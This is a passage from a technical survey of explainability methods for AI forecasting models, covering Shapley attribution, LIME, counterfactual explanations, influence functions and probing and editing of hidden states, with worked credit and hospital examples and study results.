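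In text, software can leave an input out, but the omission can itself change the forecast. Nan and colleagues report that a language model can overestimate a person's risk of disease because some fields are marked "unknown", so for tabular data they fill in values from a reference person instead. Deleting a single word can be worse, since removing "no" from "no missed payments" reverses its meaning.

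Gaps in a numerical series are just as much of a problem. If the software replaces a week of hospital bed counts with zeros, the model receives a history in which the hospital emptied and refilled. Using the long-run average instead creates a flat stretch with a sudden jump at each end. Either way, the forecast changes partly because of the break. TEMPO avoids creating gaps by scoring the trend and the seasonal pattern each as a whole.

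### Choosing what gets a score

Someone has to decide what counts as one input before the software can score anything.

| Unit | What its score can tell someone | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Which word, or part of a word, affected the forecast | Its meaning depends on the words around it, and a long record has thousands |
| Field in a form | How much the recorded income mattered | Overlapping fields share the credit in arbitrary ways |
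| Document | Whether a retrieved letter mattered | The score does not show which statement in the letter was responsible |
| Time step or patch | Which part of the history mattered | Neighboring steps carry much the same information, and removing one breaks the series |

Larger units of input take less computation and are usually easier for people to understand. *Shapley in Context* (2026) takes a language model's assessment of a firm's total risk, based on text, and divides it among separate risk headings. It argues that Shapley values measured against a fixed baseline behave as financial experts would want, for example when comparing the importance of one input across different models. This is a useful check on the arithmetic, but scores that pass it can still be based on unrealistic cases.

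Large units can also hide mistakes. For hospital discharge notes, Nan and colleagues have a language model pick eight aspects of the case and summarize each one. Each score is assigned to a summary, so it won't reveal whether that summary misreports the patient's drugs. When forecasting apple prices, the researchers repeated the whole process ten times and averaged the results because the summaries varied so much between runs.

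When the inputs are documents, the model's output may be a long answer instead of a number. *MaxShapley* (2025) found that scores were unstable when a second language model had to judge a whole new answer each time the software removed a source. Its method splits the original answer into key points and judges once how well each source supports each point. The resulting scores are steadier, but they don't show whether a source changed the answer, because a source can support a point that the model would have made without it.

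### Loans, bankruptcies and expiring licences

AlMarri and colleagues trained LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees, on 80% of about 396,000 LendingClub loans from 2007 to 2016. They gave three language models no examples, only the fields for one loan at a time and a request for the probability of repayment. LightGBM scored highest, with an AUC of 0.73, followed by Gemma-2-9B (0.67), Llama-3.1-8B (0.65) and Qwen-2.5-7B (0.61). Combining LightGBM with Gemma gave 0.70, which was worse than LightGBM alone.

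Shapley values showed that the models broadly relied on the same few inputs but weighted them differently. LightGBM's most important input by far was the loan's sub-grade, such as A3, while the grade ranked last of the ten inputs the researchers list. For all three language models, the grade ranked first. Despite these different rankings, the two kinds of model may have used nearly the same information, because a loan's sub-grade includes its grade (an A3 loan is an A loan).

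The reversed effect of the interest rate is harder to dismiss. A higher rate raised LightGBM's forecast of repayment but lowered the forecasts of all three language models. LightGBM also receives the grade and sub-grade, so its score for the interest rate may reflect only what the rate adds to those two inputs. The language models may just be applying the common-sense rule that loans with higher rates are riskier, so the opposite effects don't necessarily mean that either side is wrong.

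The follow-up study by AlMarri and colleagues tested whether language models can accurately describe how they use their inputs. It covered three forecasts: which of 7,027 Polish companies would go bankrupt within a year, which of 79,206 loans borrowers would repay, and which of 23,001 finance workers in Hong Kong would let their licences lapse. The researchers asked each model whether each numerical input would have a positive, neutral or negative impact. They then measured the actual direction from the Shapley values of 250 cases per dataset. They called an input's effect positive if its Shapley values rose as the input increased (a correlation above 0.1) and negative if they fell (a correlation below −0.1).

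| Model | AUC: bankruptcy, loans, licences | Agreement with measured direction | Agreement when also asked for a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.64, 0.67, 0.60 | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.52, 0.62, 0.44 | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.63, 0.59, 0.43 | 25.0% | 29.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.62, 0.65, 0.57 | 28.9% | 37.2% |

Guessing at random among the three answers would match 33% of the inputs on average. There were only 47 inputs across the three datasets, so guessing would usually match between about 10 and 22 of them. Gemma matched 23, or 27 when it also gave reasons. The other three models stayed within that range, so the evidence that they can report how they use the inputs is very weak.

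The language models also ranked the inputs very differently than LightGBM did. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.04 for bankruptcy, 0.15 for loans and −0.19 for licences. The models agreed with LightGBM on the direction of an input's effect 55 to 60% of the time.

### How much the mismatch proves

AlMarri and colleagues think the models based their answers on the names of the inputs. A word like "profit" sounds positive, however the model uses the number. This is plausible, but the wording of the question may also have contributed. The researchers asked what impact an input would have "on the classification task". "Positive" could be a reasonable answer for debt because debt is useful for predicting bankruptcy, even if the model treats more debt as a bad sign.

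The question was also about inputs in general. A model might describe its overall use of income badly and still give the right reason for refusing one applicant, or the reverse. A single correlation also can't describe every pattern. If a model forecasts a high risk of bankruptcy for both very young and very old companies, the correlation with age may be near zero, and the effect of age will count as neutral.

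The Shapley values are not a ground truth either. They came from four orders and five background profiles, and AlMarri and colleagues acknowledge that other choices might change them. Many of the financial ratios overlap, since several have total assets or short-term liabilities as the denominator. Some forecasts were also too poor for their explanations to matter much, with Llama and Qwen doing worse than chance on licences.

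All the language models in both studies date from 2024 and have 3 to 9 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Nobody appears to have repeated the self-report test with a leading model from 2026. Nan and colleagues came closest by calculating Shapley values for Gemini-2.5-Pro, a much stronger model, but they did not ask it to describe its own use of the inputs. On 300 LendingClub loans, its direct answers had an AUC of only about 0.53, even averaged over ten attempts, compared with 0.65 for the forecast rebuilt from scores. So a stronger model does not necessarily make better loan forecasts.

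*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) asked language models to rank the inputs of a separate credit model. When the language models were not given the credit model's attributions, their rankings only partly matched those attributions. Like AlMarri and colleagues' results, this suggests language models tend to name factors that generally matter in lending, though describing another model is a different task from describing themselves. A lender should not treat either kind of description as the "factors actually considered" that Regulation B requires.

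### What a score cannot tell an applicant

Even exact Shapley values may not show an applicant what to change, which is what she is most likely to ask. Suppose a model uses only the size of the loan. It forecasts a 20% chance of default at the background value of €10,000 and 30% at the applicant's €20,000, so the loan size scores +10 percentage points. That score compares only those two amounts, so it doesn't show whether borrowing slightly less would help, though she might conclude that it would.

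That would be true if the forecast rose steadily between the two amounts. But the score would also be +10 if the forecast climbed to 40% at €15,000 and then fell to 30% at €20,000. In that case, borrowing slightly less would raise her forecast.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. The theorem covers any attribution method that meets two conditions. The scores must add up to the difference from the background, and when a model adds up separate effects, each input's score must be its own effect. SHAP meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slope of the forecast along a path from the background to the case. If the model could be any of a rich class of functions, such as those a neural network can represent, then for any score and any local behavior, some model produces that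 score and behaves that way. So if a rule based on the score is guaranteed to recognize rising forecasts at least 80% of the time, its guaranteed rate for falling ones is at most 20%, which is no better than guessing with a biased coin.

This is a worst case, and the scores might be more reliable for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and checked whether the scores showed which way the output would move. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the immediate surroundings of a case sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. One of these simpler methods is LIME, which fits a simple stand-in model around the case. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that for one family of very simple curves, the sign of the score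 is wrong more than a quarter of the time.

The networks were small, and nobody has shown that large pretrained models behave the same way, but there is no obvious reason why a larger and more flexible model would be safer. Bilodeau and colleagues instead recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs changed to test it. A strict guarantee can take many runs. They estimate about 20,000 to find out whether a model is sensitive to small changes in any of ten inputs. But an applicant who wants to know whether a loan of €18,000 would have a lower forecast than one of €20,000 needs only one more run, if the model always gives the same forecast for the same inputs.

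### Replies to the impossibility result

Günther and colleagues reach a broader negative result, but also explain what would make attribution work. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the possible models down to a less complex set. Without assumptions about the model, SHAP and several other methods fail this test. SHAP passes if the model is known to be simple, such as a shallow decision tree. An explanation can also pass if the developer shows that it holds for all cases close to the applicant's, not only for hers. Günther and colleagues doubt that present methods would satisfy Article 86 of the EU AI Act without such additions.

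This definition is stricter than many people need. Under it, an altered case also counts as uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, because one more forecast rules out very little. But an applicant who learns that a slightly smaller loan would have been approved has learned what she wanted to know.

Correlated inputs make a forecast hard to divide, even for simple models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that methods that score each input separately fail when even one group of inputs is correlated, but that scoring groups can succeed. For LendingClub's loans, the grade, sub-grade and interest rate would share one score. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof assumes only that equally good models can rank the inputs differently. After a bank retrains its model,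 the main reason for its refusals might switch from the grade to the interest rate, with no change in accuracy.

### Methods for long texts

Newer methods make attribution practical for inputs far longer than a loan form. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) scores the sentences that a language model has read. It removes random sets of sentences, records how the probability of the model's original answer changes, and fits a weighted sum that predicts these changes. The fitting sets most weights to zero, since an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 altered versions were enough for a text of 98 sentences. But the software needs the probability of a given answer, which some commercial services do not reveal.

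Scoring sentences or documents also partly avoids Bilodeau and colleagues' objection. Someone who asks about a retrieved letter usually wants to know what the forecast would have been without it, and removing the letter shows this directly. People who ask about income more often want to know how a different amount would change the forecast, which a score does not show.

A weighted sum misses the effects of combinations of inputs. In the bank's example, a low income alone adds 6 points and a missed payment alone adds 10, but together they add 30, so 14 points come from having both. The Shapley value splits those 14 points equally between the two inputs, so it doesn't show that they come from the combination. Earlier methods for finding such interactions could handle only about 20 inputs, but *SPEX* (2025) can handle about 1,000 by assuming that only a few combinations matter. It needs roughly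 20,000 model runs for 100 inputs.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this about tenfold. The researchers noticed that when a group of words matters together, smaller groups within it usually matter too. Decision trees learn such patterns well, so the researchers fitted trees to the model's outputs on masked text and extracted the important combinations from them. On unseen masked texts, the resulting explanation predicted the model's output about 15 to 25% better than a weighted sum of single words. In earlier tests on these long texts, SHAP was less accurate than predicting the average output every time.

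In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) also fit trees, then estimate and correct the trees' errors. Their method works with thousands of inputs and had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. With many inputs, the correction can add more noise than it removes, so they recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30. Running the altered texts through a smaller language model takes less computation, but *AttriBoT* (2024) found that the smaller the substitute, the less faithful its scores were to the original model.

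These methods have largely solved the problem of excessive computation for moderately sized models. Their faithfulness can be tested by checking whether the scores predict the model's output on altered inputs that the method has not used. But Butler and colleagues tested their method on film reviews, question answering and image captions, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested theirs on question answering and news summaries. Forecasts may depend on more of the text at once than these tasks do, so a hospital would need to repeat the test on its own patients' records.

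## Simpler stand-in models and altered cases

Several of the methods for long texts fit a small, readable model, called a surrogate, to a large model's outputs. People read the surrogate as a description of the large model. Another approach looks for an altered case that would have led to a different forecast, and it needs no surrogate. Like SHAP, both approaches usually need only altered inputs and the resulting forecasts.

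### Fitting a line around one case

The best-known surrogate method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It has five steps:

1. Divide the case into parts that a person can understand, such as the words in a text or the fields in a form.
2. Make altered copies, each with a random selection of the parts missing or replaced.
3. Run the model on every copy.
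4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real case.
5. Fit a weighted sum of a few parts to the model's outputs, so that the errors on the heavily weighted copies are small.

The last step minimizes

Σ exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

where x is the real case, z is an altered copy, f is the model, g is the surrogate and D measures distance. The user sets σ, which controls how quickly the weights fall.

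In the earlier example of a bank, the model forecast a 10% chance of default for a typical applicant, 16% with a low income, 20% with a missed payment and 40% with both. Suppose the bank explains the 40%, lets D be the number of inputs it has changed, and chooses σ so that a copy with one change has a weight of 0.5. A copy with two changes then has a weight of 0.0625, and the best fit is

forecast = −0.7 + 18 (if income is low) + 22 (if a payment is missed)

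This gives the real applicant 39.3%, close to the true 40%. It gives the typical applicant −0.7%, which is impossible, but LIME is only meant to be accurate near the case it explains. If all four versions had equal weight, the scores would be 13 and 17, the same as the Shapley values. The bank's model doesn't determine which σ is right. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the sources of uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation.

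Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on readable models that used at most ten words per product review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME found more than 90% of them. The researchers also applied LIME to a classifier that sorted online messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The classifier was 94% accurate on test messages, but LIME showed that it relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting", which appeared almost only in the atheism messages. On web pages about the same subjects, the classifier was 57.3% accurate, not much better than guessing. This is good evidence that LIME can help developers find faults, though the models were tiny by current standards.

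### Replacing words instead of deleting them

LIME normally alters a text by deleting words, which can leave sentences unlike anything the model saw in training. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to fill the gaps instead. The software selects which words to keep, and the language model must copy those exactly and write new words for the rest. Half of the 20 rewrites should preserve the original answer, and the other half should push it towards a different one. For example, "no missed payments" might become "no late payments" or "several missed payments", both of which a credit model can sensibly assess.

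Mihaila and colleagues compared the scores with words that people had marked as the reason for each label. They used 150 short texts that BERT, an older and much smaller language model, had classified correctly. The AUC is the chance that a marked word gets a higher score than an unmarked one. It was 0.68 for film reviews, 0.63 for offensive posts and 0.60 for ungrammatical sentences, compared with 0.51, 0.34 and 0.26 for ordinary LIME.

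However, agreement with people shows that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful to the model. The surrogate also records only that a word changed, so replacing "terrible" with "awful" counts the same as replacing it with "wonderful". The scores therefore depend partly on the rewriter's choices. Mihaila and colleagues have not tested the method on long documents or on models that generate text, which include most of the language models people use for forecasting.

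### Surrogates for time series

*TEMPO* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2023), the forecaster built on GPT-2, uses a different kind of surrogate. It splits each series into a trend, a repeating seasonal pattern and a remainder. GPT-2 processes the three together, and the model then forecasts each one and adds the results. A forecast of 108 hospital beds might consist of 104 from the trend, 5 from the weekly pattern and −1 from the remainder. The three parts add up exactly to the forecast, but they do not show what each part depends on, because the network can use the past trend when it forecasts the seasonal part.

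To find out, Cao, Jia and colleagues fit an additive model to the output:

g(forecast) = constant + F₁(trend) + F₂(season) + F₃(remainder) + terms for combinations

Each F is a curve, much like those in the readable pneumonia model. SHAP values are then calculated from the fitted additive model, so they describe GPT-2's forecasts only as far as that model matches them. On readings from electricity transformers, the seasonal pattern had the most influence. The values are also very broad, so a hospital manager would learn that the weekly pattern mattered, but not which past weeks were responsible.

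Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026), in *NVExplain*, try to show which past measurements affect each future step. Their method slides a window along the series and records the model's hidden state Z at every position. It then measures how far the hidden state moves between one position and the next:

m = ‖Z(next) − Z(current)‖

If m is large, the newest measurement probably changed the model's internal representation of the series. The software combines these movements into scores for past measurements, giving older movements less weight, though the weights fall more slowly for forecasts further ahead. An optional second stage fits a LIME-style weighted sum for each future step. The software reshuffles whole blocks of the history and adjusts the strength of the history's cycles, rather than deleting points, to keep the altered series realistic.

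Li and colleagues tested both versions on MOMENT, a time-series foundation model, by replacing the highest-scoring measurements with the dataset's average. A forecast step passed if this changed it by more than a set amount and by clearly more than replacing random or low-scoring measurements did.

| Method | Transformers | Exchange rates | Flu-like illness | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVExplain, hidden-state movements only | 99.1% | 88.9% | 67.1% | 96.3% |
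| NVExplain with the surrogate | 96.8% | 59.9% | 50.6% | 72.1% |
| TimeSHAP (Shapley values for series) | 99.1% | 67.6% | 44.4% | 64.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 83.8% | 83.8% | 76.1% | 48.5% |
| Random scores | 13.9% | 17.3% | 17.0% | 7.4% |

Adding the surrogate lowered the pass rate slightly on the transformer data and a lot on the other three datasets. Li and colleagues think this is because a weighted sum cannot follow strongly nonlinear behavior, and they recommend relying on the surrogate only when checks show that the model is roughly linear near the case.

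The results for the hidden-state version are impressive, but they may overstate how well it works. It favors recent measurements partly because of weights that the researchers chose, not because of anything they measured in MOMENT. Replacing recent measurements with an average also breaks the series just before the forecast begins. The researchers did not compare this version with a rule that always picks the latest measurements, which would have been a useful test.

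### Good fit, wrong reasons

A surrogate's fidelity is how closely its outputs match the model's, preferably measured on altered cases that the software did not use for fitting. A surrogate with high fidelity can still miss important behavior. In the bank's example, the LIME fit accounts for about 97% of the weighted variation in the four forecasts, but it has no term for the 14 points that arise only when a low income and a missed payment occur together.

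A surrogate can match the model almost perfectly while using a different input. Suppose a model forecasts default from a loan's interest rate alone, and the lender sets that rate according to the loan's grade. If the altered cases are all realistic, the rate and the grade will always change together, and a surrogate that uses only the grade will fit very well. But a borrower who negotiated a lower rate without changing grade would get a better forecast from the model but not from the surrogate. Running the model on a case where only the rate changes would reveal the difference, even though such a loan may be unusual.

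### The smallest change that alters a decision

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to a case that would have moved the forecast across a threshold. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes telling a refused loan applicant, for example, that her income was £30,000 and that she would have been offered the loan with £45,000. She can use this explanation without understanding the model, while a surrogate is usually of little use to her. The EU's highest court has since suggested giving similar information about automated credit scores.

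To find the changed case x′, Wachter and colleagues solve

min over x′, max over λ: λ [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the score the applicant needs. The first term penalizes missing that score and the second penalizes moving far from the real case x. The software raises λ in steps until the score is close enough to the target. The distance is

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD is the median absolute deviation, which measures how much input k typically varies between people. Dividing by it puts dollars and percentage points on a common scale. Summing absolute rather than squared differences favors answers that change only a few inputs.

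Suppose an applicant scores 0.46 and needs 0.50. Each extra $1,000 of income adds 0.004 to her score, and each extra point on her debt-to-income ratio subtracts 0.005. She is 0.04 short, so she needs either

0.04 / 0.004 = 10, or $10,000 more income

0.04 / 0.005 = 8, or a ratio 8 points lower

If the MAD is $20,000 for income and 10 points for the ratio, the distances are 0.5 and 0.8, so the formula selects the higher income. But she may find it much easier to pay off debt, which is why Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several counterfactuals.

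They demonstrated the method on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their entrance exam, their earlier grades and their race. With an ordinary squared distance, one of the suggestions was a grade average of −1.6. With the distance above, the suggestions became sensible statements about exam scores. But for both Black students among the five examples, the change that would have given them an average prediction included being white, which showed that race affected their predictions. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged, however, does not show that race has no effect on the model's predictions.

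The changed case also has to be one that could exist. This is harder to ensure for images, such as a street scene with a pedestrian removed, than for a loan form. Barely visible edits to an image can completely change a network's answer, but they explain nothing useful.

### When the advice fails

The $10,000 figure is right only if each extra $1,000 of income adds 0.004 to the score. Suppose the first $6,000 adds to the score at that rate, but each $1,000 after that adds only 0.001. With $10,000 more, the applicant would score 0.488 and the bank would refuse her again. She would need $22,000 more. The bank could avoid this mistake by running the model on the altered application before giving any advice.

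The calculation also changes income while holding the debt-to-income ratio fixed, which is impossible if her debts stay the same. Suppose she earns $50,000 and pays $20,000 a year towards her debts, a ratio of 40%. If she earned $5,250 more, her ratio would fall to about 36.2%. The extra income would add 0.021 and the lower ratio 0.019, enough to reach 0.50. The increase in the original advice was nearly twice what she needed. Wachter and colleagues knowingly treat inputs as independent, partly because people can use counterfactuals to check their records for errors, and one entry may be wrong while the others are right. That is a fair reason when people are checking records, but a weaker one when they want advice about what to do next.

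Random variation in the scores causes a different problem. Suppose a language model produces the scores, and repeated scores for the same application follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02. An applicant whose average score is 0.50 will pass only half the time. To pass 95% of the time, she needs an average of about 0.533, which takes roughly $18,000 of extra income instead of $10,000. If the bank based its decision on the average of many runs, the $10,000 figure would be much more reliable.

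### Asking a language model for its own counterfactual

*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested whether language models can state what would have changed their answers. Each of seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, answered a case, rewrote it so that its answer would change, and then answered the rewritten case. One set of cases consisted of hypothetical decisions about people, including whether to grant a loan. The best model's rewrites produced the intended answer 90% of the time, and the worst model's 33%.

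Llama-3.1-70B had to revise one of a set of math problems so that the answer became 25. The correct answer to the revised problem was 22, and the model answered 26.

Seeing the original conversation also affected the results. When models forecast people's income from census data, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model confirmed 67% of its rewrites in a fresh conversation, but 99% when it could still see its earlier answer and the instruction to change it. Anyone testing a model's counterfactual should therefore use a new conversation, because the model may otherwise just be giving the answer that the earlier instruction asked for.

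A rewrite that changes a model's answer may still alter far more than necessary. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) measured this with three simple forecasting tasks: income, house prices and heart disease. Each task had only two to four inputs and fewer than 2,000 possible cases, so the researchers could run a model on every case and find the smallest change that altered its answer.

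When OpenAI's o3 was free to choose how to alter a case, the alteration always changed its answer. But its changes were much too big to show how small a change would have been enough. They overshot the nearest successful case by 16% of the full range of the data for income, 42% for house prices and 50% for heart disease. To turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house available, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases.

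When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest change, o3's changes worked about 40% of the time. Those that worked were very close to the minimum, probably because the original cases were near the threshold. Across all seven models, only 14.9% of answers were exactly the smallest change that would have worked.

Neither poor arithmetic nor random variation explains most of these failures. In a separate test, o3 always identified the closest of four cases correctly. For Llama-3.3-70B, 91.4% of the income changes that had failed still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of DeepSeek-R1-70B's chains of thought and found no explicit attempt by the model to predict its own answer to the changed case. The model often wrote as if it were explaining someone else's model. Telling it to predict its own behavior raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

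Larger models may be better at editing a text so that their own answer changes. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models from two families on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. The share of edits that changed the model's answer rose 12 points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between this skill and general ability, but they also measured whether each edit was as small as possible, which is harder than changing the answer. All of these models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the figures may be out of date.

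Kalyvas and colleagues also found that asking a model to name its key reasons first made its edits smaller and closer to the evidence people had highlighted. But the edits were less likely to change the model's answer, so the explanations were less faithful even though they looked better.

Training might help models explain their answers more accurately. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) describes a method that asks a model which outside information it relied on, such as a retrieved passage or a user's suggestion. The method then measures whether that information affected the answer, replaces any false statement with a true one, and trains the model on the corrected text. The paper reports that models became better at identifying what they had used. However, recognizing that a document affected an answer is still much easier than knowing how much more income an applicant would need to get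 a different decision.

For a loan, there is little reason to rely on the model's own account of its behavior. If the score rises steadily with income and does not vary between runs, software can repeatedly halve the range to find the income increase needed for approval. For increases up to $32,000, this takes about five runs to get within $1,000. A language model could still help by suggesting which inputs to try.

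### What if the training data had been different?

Counterfactuals can also concern a model's training, as in the earlier example of a forecast that would have been 22% without one city hospital's records. Retraining gives the answer directly, but for a large model this is usually far too expensive. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate the answer without retraining. For one training example z, the estimated change in a forecast is

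change ≈ (1/n) ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

n is the number of training examples. ∇L(z) is how the example's error changes with small changes in the parameters, and ∇f(x) is how the forecast changes with them. H is the curvature of the average training error, which determines how far the parameters would move if the example were removed.

A forecaster that averages the outcomes of ten past borrowers, three of whom defaulted, gives a 30% chance of default. If one defaulter is removed, the formula gives an estimate of 23%, close to the true answer of two in nine, or 22.2%. If all three are removed, adding the three estimated changes gives a forecast of 9%, but the true answer is 0%. The method works best for small changes, but people often want to know the effect of removing a whole hospital or a whole year of loans.

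Pretraining makes this much harder. H has a row and a column for every parameter, so for TimesFM-3 it would contain about 10¹⁷ numbers. Researchers therefore have to approximate it. Checking the result also takes a lot of computation. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) retrained models from scratch without the examples that seemed most influential, but only for four test samples and with a training set of roughly 17,000 examples.

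Evidence that the estimates are accurate for language models is mixed. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), recent studies found that the estimates can correspond only weakly to the real effects of removing or reweighting examples. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested several versions of the method on language-model pretraining. High-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the property under investigation, and the results varied with the version and model size.

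If 50 news articles report the same bankruptcy, removing one may not change the forecast, even though removing all 50 would. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds that such redundancy makes attribution less accurate. It also describes two common tests of attribution methods. One checks whether a method's scores predict the outputs of models retrained on random parts of the data, and the other checks whether the scores rank known supporting examples first. A method could do well on the second test by finding articles on the right subject, even if the model would have made the same forecast without them.

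*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that explanation is the distinctive use of this research, because the examples that influenced a model most are not necessarily the ones to train it on next. But these explanations are now mainly available to developers, because a bank that rents a language model or downloads TimesFM-3 cannot calculate the influence of training records it has never seen.

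Tabular foundation models are a partial exception because a bank supplies the past loans as input. It can run the model again without the loans from one branch and see exactly how they affected a forecast, with no retraining. The influence of the original pretraining data remains unknown.

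## Looking inside the model

Most of the methods described so far compare a model's inputs with its outputs. Someone who has the model's parameters can also record its hidden states, search them for information, and alter them partway through the calculation to see whether the forecast changes. This addresses the hardest kind of black box more directly, a network whose internal numbers have no agreed meaning.

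### Training a probe

A probe is a small model that tries to read some property of the input from the hidden states. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether TimesFM-3 picks up how fast its bed numbers are rising. A researcher could generate thousands of series with known slopes, run the model on each one, and save the 1,280 numbers that one of its layers computes at a given position. The researcher then fits a weighted sum to the known slopes:

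estimated slope = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₁₂₈₀h₁₂₈₀ + b

Fitting changes only the weights w and the constant b, not TimesFM-3 itself. If the estimates are also accurate on new series, the layer contains the slope in a form that can be recovered with a weighted sum.

Recovering the slope from a layer with a probe is weak evidence that the network computed it. A weighted sum of the raw bed counts can also recover a slope, so the network may have only passed its input along. The researcher should fit the same kind of probe to the raw input and compare the results. If the probe fails, the layer may still hold the slope in a more complicated form. A more flexible probe might find it, but that probe might also be computing the slope itself.

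### Information that the forecast ignores

Imagine a tiny network with two hidden numbers. The first, h₁, is today's bed count and the second, h₂, is the day of the week. The last step is

forecast = 20 + 0.8h₁ + 0h₂

A probe would identify the weekday perfectly, even though the weekday has no effect on the forecast. Saying that the network encodes that it is Sunday would be true in a sense, but it wouldn't explain the forecast. Finding out what the forecast uses requires changing something and running the network again.

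Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical Parameters*, compared the two kinds of evidence in nine time-series foundation models. They generated artificial series from thirteen laws, such as a straight trend, a regular oscillation and a pull back towards an average. They then made pairs of histories that shared everything, even the random noise, apart from one property. For example, one history might rise by one bed a day and the other by two. Because they knew the law, they also knew how the two forecasts ought to differ over the next 16 steps. They scored each model with

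response = Σ (actual change × expected change) / Σ (expected change)²

after subtracting the average from each set of changes, so that shifting the whole forecast up or down does not count. If the expected changes over three days are −2, 0 and 2 beds and the forecast changes by −1, 0 and 1, the response is (2 + 0 + 2) / (4 + 0 + 4) = 0.5. A negative score means that the forecast moved the wrong way.

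Noise limits what anyone can learn from a short history, so Yang and colleagues divided the model's response by that of a reference forecaster given the law and every other detail of the series. For the probes, they divided the correlation between estimated and true values by the reference forecaster's correlation. A score of 1 matches the reference.

The main comparison covers seven laws with one changing property each, which gives 63 pairs of model and property. The probe scored above 0.95 in 42 pairs, but 20 of those had a response below 0.5, including five where the forecast moved in the wrong direction. Across all 63 pairs, the median response was 0.46, and only 15 pairs had a response within 20% of the reference.

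| Model | How well a probe reads the slope | How far the forecast follows it |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.37 | 1.01 |
| Sundial | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Time-MoE | 1.00 | −0.45 |
| TTM-R2 | 1.00 | −0.69 |
| Timer-XL | 1.00 | −0.82 |

When the history rose more steeply, the forecasts of the last three models tended to rise less steeply, even though a probe could recover the slope almost perfectly. TimesFM-3's forecasts, by contrast, followed the slope almost exactly, but the probe recovered it poorly, and a more flexible probe did not help. How well a probe recovers information therefore does not reliably show whether the forecast uses it.

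Probes are still useful. For oscillations, where readability varied a lot between models, the models whose hidden states were easier to read also tended to respond better (a rank correlation of 0.92). One of the laws is the hospital's formula with noise added, so its property corresponds to the 0.8 in that formula. No single number in TimesFM-3 corresponds to the 0.8, but a weighted sum of its hidden numbers recovers the property at 0.97 of the reference, and the forecast responds at 0.85. The property could not be recovered this way from the raw input alone, so the network's processing had made it readable.

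A weak response can be reasonable, because real trends often fade and a model trained on real data may have learned to discount them. That could explain a response of 0.5 but hardly one of −0.82. Yang and colleagues also added artificial trends to real series. At the strongest setting, the response was 0.89 on electricity use and 0.71 on weather, but −0.62 on readings from an electricity transformer. Developers therefore cannot assume that a model handles trends the same way on different kinds of series.

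### Editing a hidden state

A researcher can also change part of a hidden state and then let the rest of the network run as normal. Ablation removes that part, usually by setting it to zero or an average, and editing sets it to a chosen value. If the forecast barely changes after an ablation, it probably did not depend on that part, although another part may hold a copy of the same information.

Yang and colleagues used edits to find out why the responses were so weak. For each pair of histories, they calculated how sensitive the forecast was to each hidden number, then used this to calculate and apply a small edit that should produce the expected change. The edits succeeded for all 63 pairs of model and property, with a median response of 1.00. The models could therefore produce the right forecasts, but changing the history did not move their hidden states in the right direction. The median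 cosine between the actual movement and the edit was 0.028, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Nearly all of the movement (99.6%, measured by squared length) was in directions that have no immediate effect on the forecast.

We can see how this happens in the tiny network. Suppose its last step is forecast = 100 + 5h₁ + 0h₂, and a steeper history raises h₂ by 3 but h₁ by only 0.1. A probe can easily read the slope from h₂, but the forecast rises by 0.5. Manually raising h₁ by 1 would raise the forecast by 5.

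A successful edit is therefore evidence that people can steer the forecast, not that the model normally works that way, as Yang and colleagues point out. Finding a simple set of directions that control a forecast is also weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. When Yang and colleagues calculated edits for deliberately mismatched targets, taken from other series, the edits had just as simple a structure as the correct ones in 51 of the 63 pairs.

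### Splitting hidden states into features

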